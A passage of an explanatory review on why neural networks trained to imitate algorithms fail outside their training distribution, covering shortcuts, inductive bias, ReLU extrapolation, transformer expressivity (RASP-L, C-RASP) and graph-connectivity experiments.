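# Why neural networks that imitate an algorithm fail outside their training data

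## What it means to imitate an algorithm

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually from random starting values, until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. Those examples often come from a process that works quite differently from the network, such as a sorting routine, a chess engine, a simulation of the planets, or a brain. We call that process the target, and the network that learns to reproduce its outputs the imitator. When the target is also a neural network, this kind of training is called distillation, and the target and imitator are called the teacher and student.

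The networks in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) train mostly on lists of 16 different whole numbers in random order, and have to write each list out from smallest to largest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a network to predict their next positions. In both cases a person could write down the rule that produces the outputs in a few lines, but the network is given only the outputs.

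The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training examples come from, together with how often each input appears. An input that appears in it rarely or never is out of distribution (OOD). For a network trained only on lists of 16 numbers, a list of any other length is OOD. Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers care about it partly because long training examples are scarce and take a lot of computation to process. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) also describes it as a natural test of whether a model has learned the underlying rule. Transformers pass this test on some algorithmic tasks but appear to fail it on most.

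### How a transformer computes

Most of the imitators in this literature are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The input is a string of tokens, which are characters or fragments of words. An input stage turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually encodes the token's position as well. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention scores each position against the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Usually, a score s becomes the weight e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all positions. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After attention, a small network transforms the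 vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to determine the next token, appends that token to the input, and repeats the process.

A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to output, and it uses the same number of layers regardless of input length. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, whereas an ordinary sorting routine loops until it has finished. A transformer can get extra sequential steps by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back. This text is called a scratchpad or chain of thought. The weights do not change during this process, or during in-context learning, when a model adapts to examples placed in its input.

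### Why the examples do not settle the rule

If an imitator agrees with its target on every training example, many other functions do too. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner who has tasted six of them must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers for those two bowls. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both bowls in one combination, right about one bowl in two combinations, and wrong about both in the remaining one. Averaged over the four combinations, every learner's error is therefore one half.

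The no-free-lunch theorem extends this count to learning problems in general. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on inputs outside its training set. For yes-or-no questions, that accuracy is 50%. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of the result in the 1990s.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a poor basis for judging machine learning as a whole, because it gives every labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the labels already seen then carry no information about the rest. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) report in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets compress well, which random labellings almost never do. They also find that neural networks, even language models with random, untrained weights,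 tend to produce outputs that a short program could generate.

A procedure that derives a rule from examples alone must still have some way of choosing among the rules that fit them. Its tendency to choose some rules over others is called its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins cite a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias any ground for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". In a neural network, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together produce this bias.

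A bias towards simple rules helps a network learn the target algorithm when that algorithm is the simplest rule that fits the training data. If a simpler rule also fits, the same bias leads the network to a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the target's procedure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes, because the moons were also smaller. A standard fully connected network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the layout changed. A convolutional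 network trained on the same pictures could not have learned this shortcut, because it has a different inductive bias and treats all parts of an image alike.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. Imitating an algorithm removes most of that vagueness, because the algorithm can also be run on the new input, and its output is the right answer.

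### A target small enough to check by hand

Suppose the target accepts strings made of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s (0^n 1^n, with n ≥ 1), such as 01 and 0011, and rejects all other strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose also that the training set contains every non-empty string of length three or less. Of these 14 strings, the target accepts only 01.

The rule "accept 01 and nothing else" fits all 14 training examples without counting or comparing the two halves of a string. Because the training set contains every string of length three or less, no test on those lengths can distinguish the rule from the target. Of the 16 strings of length four, the target accepts only 0011. The rule rejects all 16, so it scores 93.75% while misclassifying the only string it should accept.

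Other rules fit the 14 examples equally well, and their scores at length four come out in an awkward order.

| Rule, correct on all 14 training strings | Accepts at length four | Accuracy at length four |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only 01 | nothing | 93.75% |
| Accept if the string starts with 0 and has as many 0s as 1s | 0011, 0101, 0110 | 87.5% |
| Accept if the length is even, the first symbol is 0 and the last is 1 | 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 | 81.25% |
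| The target, 0^n 1^n | 0011 | 100% |

Of the three wrong rules, the one that captures the least of the target scores highest. The problem gets worse with longer strings. At length ten, the rule "accept only 01" is right on 1,023 of 1,024 strings, or 99.9%, even though it rejects the only string it should accept. An average over all inputs can therefore hide a total failure on the inputs that matter. Scoring the strings to accept separately from the strings to reject would show the failure, with 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

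The example adapts one from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about models that solve each subproblem in a separate context. In their version, the training strings have a maximum length of four, and the shortcut is a list of two strings, 01 and 0011. They define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the target on every training input but has a shorter description. A learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits the training data will therefore pick the shortcut over the target.

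If a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits n independent training examples, and that rule takes k bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 0.7%. The bound applies to both the shortcut and the target algorithm, but it does not cover inputs from other distributions. More varied training data can change which rule is shortest, because a shortcut that lists cases needs another entry each time the permitted length grows by two, while the general rule stays the same size. How closely a real network's bias tracks description length is an empirical question.

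### Three causes of failure

A network that imitates an algorithm may fail outside its training distribution because it lacks expressive power, meaning that no setting of its weights could compute the target. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems for transformers. Without a scratchpad, and with numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can recognise only languages in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with and, or, not and majority gates. This limit excludes many familiar algorithms only if TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. It does not exclude the language 0^n 1^n, because at any given length a circuit need only compare the input with one fixed string.

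Suitable weights often exist but training does not find them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether a path joins two nodes in any graph up to 3^L links across. Whether training produces that algorithm depends on the examples. If too many of the training graphs exceed that size, the model learns a crude heuristic based on how many links each node has. The order of training can also matter. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyses a shallow transformer on a simple language defined by the occurrence of one symbol. Updating the attention weights once and then training the output layer provably fails for some choice of symbol. With the same network and task, training the output layer both before and after the attention update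 succeeds.

Some networks appear to have the procedure but carry it out unreliably. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers can remember a single bit. The input is a series of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the bit most recently written. A two-layer transformer can represent this task exactly. The transformers in the study were trained on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and they could look perfect on new strings of the same kind. On strings with far more or far fewer "ignore" instructions, they made scattered errors, and the error rate varied with the random seed, which fixes the starting weights or the order of the data. An older recurrent design, which carries a stored state from one token to the next, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

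One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that attention spreads over too many positions. If the correct position scores 5 points higher than every other, the formula for attention weights gives it about 91% of the weight when there are 16 positions, but only about 23% when there are 512.

Large language models execute unreliably even on tasks that need no planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were close to perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having given every total correctly. If a model is right with probability p at each step, independently, it completes t steps without error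 with probability p^t, so a model with 99% accuracy per step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B did much worse, and its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. By planting mistakes in earlier turns, Sinha and colleagues showed that past errors in the context make new ones more likely. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, and the best of them at the time, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. *LEAD* (2026) also supplies the solution strategy in the prompt, and still finds that errors compound over long sequences of simple steps.

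It can be hard to tell whether a network executes the right procedure badly or has learned a different one. A transformer that fails on one flip-flop string in a thousand could be doing either, since a different procedure may give the right answer on nearly every string, and its error rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. The distinction still matters because the right fix depends on the cause. More training data cannot help a network that is unable to express the target algorithm, and a deeper network may not help if the training examples favor a shortcut.

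Researchers disagree about which of these causes matters most and what would remove it. Some think the architecture determines what an imitator can learn, while others think the training data do. A third group holds that written steps or external tools repair the imitation, and a fourth that a network with fixed weights cannot imitate a system that keeps learning. Their disputes depend on whether accurate prediction is evidence that a network has learned the mechanism, how much of its behaviour comes from the target and how much from its starting weights, whether language models run the algorithms they appear to know, and whether anyone can foresee the failures.

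## The view that the architecture decides

Training examples determine a network's outputs only on the inputs they cover. On the architectural view, the operations built into the network determine its outputs beyond the training range, and more training within that range improves the fit there without changing the outputs outside it. The clearest evidence comes from networks that learn curves, because their outputs outside the range are easy to calculate.

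### Straight lines beyond the data

Most networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a fixed function, the activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is a flat line that bends into a straight slope at zero. Adding such graphs together and applying ReLU again in the next layer produces only more straight pieces. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output is therefore a chain of straight segments, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last corner on either side.

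Suppose such a network has learned to square numbers between −1 and 4, and its graph consists of ten chords of the curve y = x², all equally wide. The chord between a and b follows the line (a + b)x − ab. It lies above x² by (x − a)(b − x), which reaches its maximum of (b − a)²/4 halfway along. Each chord is 0.5 wide, so the largest error in this range is 0.0625, while the target rises to 16. The last chord runs from 3.5 to 4 along the line 7.5x − 14. At x = 8 that line gives 46, but the right answer is 64.

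A finer fit barely improves the prediction outside the range. With a hundred chords, the largest error inside the range drops to 0.000625, a hundredth of what it was, but extending the last chord to x = 8 still gives only 47.8. As the chords get shorter, the prediction approaches 48, the height at x = 8 of the tangent drawn at x = 4, so the error there never falls below 16.

A ReLU network's output is made of finitely many linear pieces, so along any direction from the origin it eventually becomes a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens just outside the training data. For two-layer networks, the paper proved that the slope along any such direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks like one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with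 finite networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training data with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions, provided the training inputs lay in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs only negative values, the errors outside the data were much larger. The activation function also affected which functions a network could extrapolate. Networks that used the S-shaped tanh function could extrapolate a tanh target, given a wide enough training range, but not other functions. A two-layer network whose units square their summed inputs extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

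Smooth activations do not remove the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. One used GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers. At x = 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues claim runaway error only for networks that have unbounded outputs and do not rescale their internal values. They cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that large networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant answer instead, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Such an answer may look more plausible than a runaway line, but it doesn't follow the target either.

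If the architecture determines how a network behaves outside its training data, a designer who knows the target should be able to build in the right behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested this on shortest paths with graph neural networks, which store a vector at each node and update it from the neighbours' vectors. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance to a node by adding each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting link and keeping the smallest total. Most graph networks sum the neighbours' contributions, so the trained part has to imitate the minimum, which isn't linear. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained part only needs to add two numbers. Networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated much better to graphs with new sizes, shapes and link lengths. For bodies moving under gravity, supplying the pull between each pair as an input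 also improved extrapolation.

### How many steps fit in a forward pass

For algorithms such as sorting, which have no slope for a network to extend, the architectural argument starts from the number of sequential steps the network can take.

Theorists analyse a transformer as a circuit of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates, or the number of steps that must happen one after another. In TC⁰, the class introduced above, circuits have the same depth for inputs of every length, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length. A transformer layer multiplies, adds and divides numbers. With limited numerical precision, these circuits can do the same operations, including adding up a long list. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be written as such a circuit. This holds even if the precision grows as a power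 of the input length, according to work summarised in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

Without a scratchpad, a transformer has to replace a loop over its input with a parallel method. Otherwise, its answers will go wrong once the input needs more passes than its layers can perform.

The depth limit cannot explain every failure. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, is one of the best-known tasks on which transformers fail on strings longer than those they were trained on, yet a circuit of fixed depth can compute it. The obvious procedure keeps one bit in memory and flips it at every 1, which takes as many steps as there are symbols. A circuit can count the 1s in parallel instead. One row of gates tests whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to its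 full length. The next row compares neighbouring tests to find the exact count, and a last gate checks whether that count is even. The depth is the same for every length, so parity belongs to TC⁰.

### Ranking tasks by the memory they need

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, ran the largest early test of whether architecture predicts such failures. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, ranked by the least powerful kind of machine that can solve each one. Tasks at the lowest level need only a fixed number of internal states. Parity is one of these, because the machine only has to remember one bit. Tasks at the next level also need a stack, a pile from which the machine can reach only the top item. Reversing a string is an example, because symbols come off the stack in the opposite order to how they went on. Tasks at the highest level in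 the study, such as writing a string out twice, need a tape that the machine can read and write at any point.

Delétang and colleagues trained all models on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They reported the best result over ten random seeds because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the task at all. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for five of the tasks. Guessing scores 50%, except on bucket sort, where it scores 20%. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, and it can learn to count.

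| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | Recurrent + stack | Recurrent + tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fixed states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Bucket sort | Tape | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

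If a score of 90% counts as success, the plain recurrent network solved 4 of the 15 tasks, the version with a stack solved 7, and the version with a tape solved 11. The ranking predicted most results for these three. Delétang and colleagues also examined a recurrent network trained on parity and found that its internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last symbol read. The network had therefore learned a small state machine. More data and longer training did not help the architectures that failed, even though the models could fit the training range perfectly.

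Transformers solved only two tasks, and their results did not follow the ranking, since they solved bucket sort, at the highest level, but failed on parity, at the lowest. Bucket sort requires only counting how often each symbol occurs, which attention can do without tracking order. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding position and suspected that the position labels caused many of the failures, because on long inputs the labels took values that had not appeared in training. The transformers also had to produce the whole answer in one pass, without reading back their own output, so the results do not carry over directly to language models that generate one token at a time.

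### Tasks with short transformer programs

A transformer has no stack or tape, so a ranking of tasks based on them doesn't suit it. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) instead measured a task by the program that solves it in a language made from a transformer's operations. They started from RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed. A RASP program can change each element of a sequence separately, and it can fetch information from other positions by matching, as attention does. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and the language has no loops. Zhou and colleagues restricted RASP to what they judged learnable and called the result RASP-L. It allows only small whole numbers, and a program may compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not do other arithmetic on positions.

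According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer with near-perfect accuracy on the training distribution is likely to generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on if three conditions hold: a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution has a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

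Counting meets these conditions. The prompt gives two numbers, and the model writes out every whole number from the first to the second. A short program can do this by finding the two numbers and checking the last token written. If that token equals the second number, the program stops. Otherwise, it writes the next number. These steps are the same for sequences of any length. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens was almost perfect on sequences of 100.

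Transformers can succeed or fail at copying longer strings depending on whether symbols repeat. If all the symbols in a string are different, a program can look up the symbol it has just written, see what followed it in the prompt and write that next. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string uses only two symbols, each appears many times, so the program has to calculate the exact position to read from. RASP-L does not allow that calculation, and the transformers failed completely on longer strings. They also showed no length generalisation on addition or parity.

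Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to predict how to make addition generalise to longer numbers. They marked matching digits of the two numbers with the same letter, so that a program could find them by lookup, and had the model write the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry was known when it was needed. With these changes, a short RASP-L program can do the addition. Most runs trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. This result is stronger evidence for the conjecture than the sorting of tasks into easy and hard, because the conjecture came before the result. Zhou and colleagues concede that the conjecture is not fully formal. It gives no estimate of how far a model will generalise, and finding the shortest program that fits a training set is usually infeasible.

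A later programming language, C-RASP, makes the idea precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program counts the positions up to the current one that satisfy some condition, and compares sums of such counts with fixed numbers. A short program of this kind can recognise 0^n 1^n, the language from the opening example, by checking that the string contains at least one 0, that the number of 0s equals the number of 1s, and that the number of 0s with a 1 before them is zero. The C-RASP hypothesis is that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express, so it predicts that they will do so on 0^n 1^n.

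*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that no C-RASP program computes parity. On strings that contain only the symbol a, each comparison between counts and fixed numbers gives the same answer once the string is long enough. Programs can nest one count inside another, but the same reasoning applies at every level, so the program's answer eventually stops changing as the string grows. The length, however, alternates between even and odd with each added symbol, so no program of this basic kind can recognise strings of even length. The proof then shows that adding some simple operations on positions does not make parity expressible.

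Zetzsche and colleagues call the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalisation they know of, but they also describe a result that seems to contradict it. The task is parity restricted to strings with at most k copies of the symbol a. For any fixed k, C-RASP can express this by listing the permitted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to k), so transformers should generalise, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50.

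The proposed answer is that the program's size matters as well as its existence. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of examples that guarantees length generalisation grows at most exponentially with program size. Earlier bounds were exponentials of exponentials. The program for restricted parity lists a number of cases proportional to k, so its bound is exponential in k. A program that checks whether a symbol occurs more than k times only has to write down k, which takes about log k digits, so its bound grows as a power of k. In their experiments, models generalised much better on threshold tasks than on restricted parity. This fits the explanation, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because it shows how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary. It also concerns an idealised learner that checks every possible program against the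 data, whereas transformers learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps.

### Learning to track a state

Recurrent networks have the loop that transformers lack, since they update their stored state with the same weights at every symbol. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency to update step by step an induction bias, after the step in a mathematical proof that carries a result from one number to the next. A transformer can look back over the whole input at every position and work out the state from scratch, so nothing in its design favours a rule it could reuse at every length.

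Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the difference by giving networks sequences of numbers to add modulo m, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by m. With m = 2, this is parity. They searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, and tested on new sequences from the same range of lengths. The study took more than 190,000 training runs.

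A six-layer transformer needed 549 examples to learn parity on sequences of up to 10 numbers when the training data gave only the final answer. An LSTM needed 21, and a dense state-space model, which is also recurrent, needed 27. For sequences of up to 20 numbers, the transformer failed even with the largest training set, while the LSTM needed 64 examples. These difficulties arose within the training distribution, so they count against the idea that a transformer struggles only when inputs are longer than those it has seen.

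Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether examples of one length help a network learn other lengths. They trained a separate network for each length from 2 to 10, added up the number of examples these networks needed, and divided the total by the number a single network needed to learn all the lengths. A ratio well above 1 means the single network reuses what it learns across lengths. For addition modulo 5 with only the final answer given, the ratio was 21 for the LSTM, 35 for the state-space model and 0.82 for the transformer. When the transformer learned to write out the running totals after the input, its ratio fell to 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed over three times as many examples as the nine separate networks combined. On sequences twice as long as those in training, no transformer in the study got more than 4% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

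The advantage of recurrent networks depends on how the training data show the steps. When the running totals came after the input, transformers needed 744 examples to learn parity on sequences of up to 20, and LSTMs needed about 13,400. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this difference to memory, since an LSTM has to fit the whole sequence into its state before it starts to write. The networks were small and started from random weights, so the exact ratio may not hold for large language models.

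A designer can also keep attention and add a loop to the transformer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. Copying, parity and addition can all be solved by running a short RASP-L program repeatedly. The looped models generalised in length better than the ordinary designs tested. They were trained without intermediate steps, using only final answers and the number of steps each problem needs, but a person had to know something about the algorithm to supply that number.

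### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues state the architectural view most boldly. They claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is "structurally equivalent to the underlying data-generating mechanism". They mean that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism, and that this correspondence preserves the relations between them on every permitted input. If the mechanism squares its input, a formula that does the same meets this condition, but a chain of straight segments fitted to examples of squaring does not, however small its error on those examples.

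The criterion, which Rocha and colleagues call exactness at inference, applies to whatever produces the answer at prediction time, so training may involve any amount of approximation. One system they discuss, by Evans and Grefenstette, uses gradient descent to search for a logical rule, then extracts the rule and discards the network. The system was trained on whole numbers from 0 to 6, and the extracted rule works on numbers of any size.

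Rocha and colleagues extend the criterion to rules about people and objects. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent holds for anyone. Some networks store a separate trained vector for each person and represent "parent of" as a shift from one vector to another. They can answer questions about the families in their training data, but members of a new family have no trained vectors to apply the shift to. Networks do generalise to new individuals when their designers have kept each person's identity out of the part that learns the rule.

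The criterion risks restating what it is meant to explain. Suppose the target is insertion sort, which takes items one at a time and slots each into place, but a network learns merge sort, which sorts short pieces and joins them. Both routines return the same list for every input. If equivalence requires the network's steps to match the target's, this network fails the criterion but still extrapolates perfectly, so the criterion is false. If equivalence requires only the same output on every input, the criterion just means that a network gives right answers on new inputs when it computes the right function there. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the mechanism is the relation between a list and its sorted version, which both routines compute. That would answer the counterexample but bring the criterion closer to a restatement.

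The criterion is more useful when a network's design shows, before any training, what the network can represent exactly. A ReLU network can represent the absolute value of x exactly, since its graph is two straight lines, and it extrapolates that function with almost no error if the training data include the corner. It cannot represent x² exactly, and it fails to extrapolate it. This contrast supports the idea that representation matters, because the network and the training method are the same in both cases. But the prediction follows from the geometry of ReLU networks, which Xu and colleagues had already worked out, and the general criterion adds little to it.

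A more original part is a rule for networks that mix exact and trained components. An output has the weaknesses of every trained component on the path to it, and no others. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a target that depends only on distance from a centre. Their network calculated the distance exactly and used a trained component for the rest. Its error stayed at about 0.05 for angles absent from the training data. For new distances, which the trained component had to handle, the error was 4.88, about twice that of a network with no built-in structure. The rule predicted where the network would fail, but not that it would do worse than the unstructured one.

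Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One would be a trained approximation that exactly matches a target that is not piecewise linear, on new inputs chosen to break it. This test is strict because even a useful approximation has some error. A network that stayed within 1% of the truth at ten times its training range would satisfy most users and still fail this test. Another would be a target that a network cannot represent exactly, but on which generalisation kept improving with scale without slowing. This second test is easier to run, and it bears directly on whether larger models will remove the problem.

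The criterion is also difficult to apply to a trained network. Good predictions within the training distribution do not establish equivalence, so a network that predicts planetary orbits accurately may not have represented Newton's laws.

### Expressing a procedure and learning it

Many of these arguments go from what a network can express to what it will learn, although training can fail to find weights that would compute the target. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that when an architecture failed in their own experiments, they could not rule out that some setting of its weights would have solved the task.

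Squaring provides a small example. A single layer of ten ReLU units can exactly represent the ten equal chords described earlier, with one unit for the starting slope and one for each of the nine corners, so it can achieve a largest error of 0.0625. When Rocha and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on the same range, training did not find weights that good, and the network's largest error was 0.270, more than four times as much.

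*How Far Can Transformers Reason* (2024) raises the same objection to RASP-L. A large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations together chaotically until training strengthens a useful one, so the existence of a short program doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn it easily. The paper also predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn parity, even though RASP-L has no short program for it. If a transformer mostly ignores positions, its first layer roughly averages the input, and that average depends on how many 1s there are. The prediction is only that the transformer can learn the task, not that it will generalise to longer strings. Sorting, by contrast, is a task that RASP-L handles, yet the sorting networks described in the previous section can learn an algorithm that does not work at other lengths.

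Defenders of the architectural view can answer that the architecture also shapes what training finds. The comparison between LSTMs and transformers supports this, since both can represent parity on short sequences but one needs far fewer examples to learn it. But the same architecture can succeed or fail depending on its training examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that LSTMs were perfectly accurate on sequences twice as long as any in training when training gave them the running parity at each symbol. When the same running values came only after the whole sequence, accuracy at double length was close to chance. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers generalised on the counting task when trained on a range of lengths, but not when trained on a single length.

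## The view that the training data decide

On the data view, the training examples determine which function a network learns, out of all those it could compute. A better choice of examples can therefore lead the same network to learn the target algorithm instead of a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues' counting result is typical of the evidence for this view.

### Finding paths in a graph

Ye and colleagues provide the most detailed case. They trained two-layer standard transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path joins them. The training graphs were random, with 20 nodes and an 8% chance of a link between any two. The networks got nearly every new graph of this kind completely right. Ye and colleagues also tested them on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node links to every other), and the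 networks got almost none of these completely right.

Ye and colleagues proved a 3^L bound for a simplified transformer with L layers, so two layers should be enough for a ten-node chain, whose ends are nine links apart. The bound comes from multiplying matrices. The graph can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are linked or are the same node, and a 0 otherwise. The entries of A² then count the two-step walks from i to j. Because a walk can stay at a node for a step, the entry of A^k for i and j is positive exactly when j is at most k links from i. A high enough power of A therefore shows, for every pair of nodes, whether they are connected.

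The simplified transformer starts with a table that places A and the identity matrix I side by side. Its attention step multiplies the table by its own transpose to get scores, then multiplies the scores by the table. With the simplest weights, the scores in the first layer are I + A², and multiplying them by A gives A + A³. The second layer starts from a table containing A³, so it reaches A⁹, and each further layer also triples the distance covered.

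The limit is exact if the weights are not negative. Ye and colleagues proved that, for any such weights, a model with L layers fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1, where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Their experiments did not force the weights to be non-negative. In these, simplified models with two and three layers were over 99% accurate on nodes up to 9 and 27 links apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that.

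The shortcut comes from a second part of the same weights. If a network treats nodes the same however they are numbered, its attention weights split into two components. One passes information only along links and computes powers of the adjacency matrix A. The other adds up information from all nodes regardless of links, so it can use only the number of links each node has. It classifies two nodes as connected when both have many links. This often works on random graphs, where nodes with many links tend to belong to the same large group. In a graph made of two separate ten-node cliques, every node has nine links, so the rule classifies all 190 pairs as connected and is wrong for the 100 pairs with one node in each clique.

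Early in training both components grow, because both give the right answer for pairs that are close together. After that, disconnected graphs weaken the second component, which counts links, because it gives high scores to pairs of nodes that no path joins. Connected nodes more than 3^L links apart strengthen it, because the powers of A that the network can compute are all zero for such a pair, and only the link-counting component can raise the score. This component shrinks to nothing if graphs within the 3^L limit dominate the training set, but survives if connected graphs beyond the limit make up a large enough share.

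This analysis suggests the odd remedy of discarding correctly labelled examples that are too hard. Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with a diameter above nine and retrained the two-layer standard transformer. It then generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. In the simplified model, the filter could let through a small share of larger graphs without harm. That model stayed perfect on the chains as long as the path-following component made up more than about 90% of its weights, measured by their squared size.

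Removing too many graphs also caused failures. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model, whose limit is a diameter of three, only on graphs with diameters up to two, it handled the shorter test chains but not the longer ones. With diameters up to four, it struggled on both. It did best with diameters up to three.

The theory fits less well with the finding that adding layers to the standard transformer did not fix the original failure. Three layers raise the diameter limit to 27, and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19, so none of the training graphs was too hard. The theory therefore does not explain why the link-counting rule persisted. Ye and colleagues infer from their cut-off experiments that the training set must also contain graphs right at the limit. Random 20-node graphs cannot reach the limit of a network with three or more layers, so the training data a network needs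 depend on its depth.

### Copying the token after a trigger

In the graph task, some training examples exceeded the network's capacity. A network can also learn a shortcut when every example is within its capacity, as *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed with a simple copying task. A special trigger token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and at its second appearance the model has to output the token that followed the first. The general solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. Language models use induction heads to continue patterns in their input.

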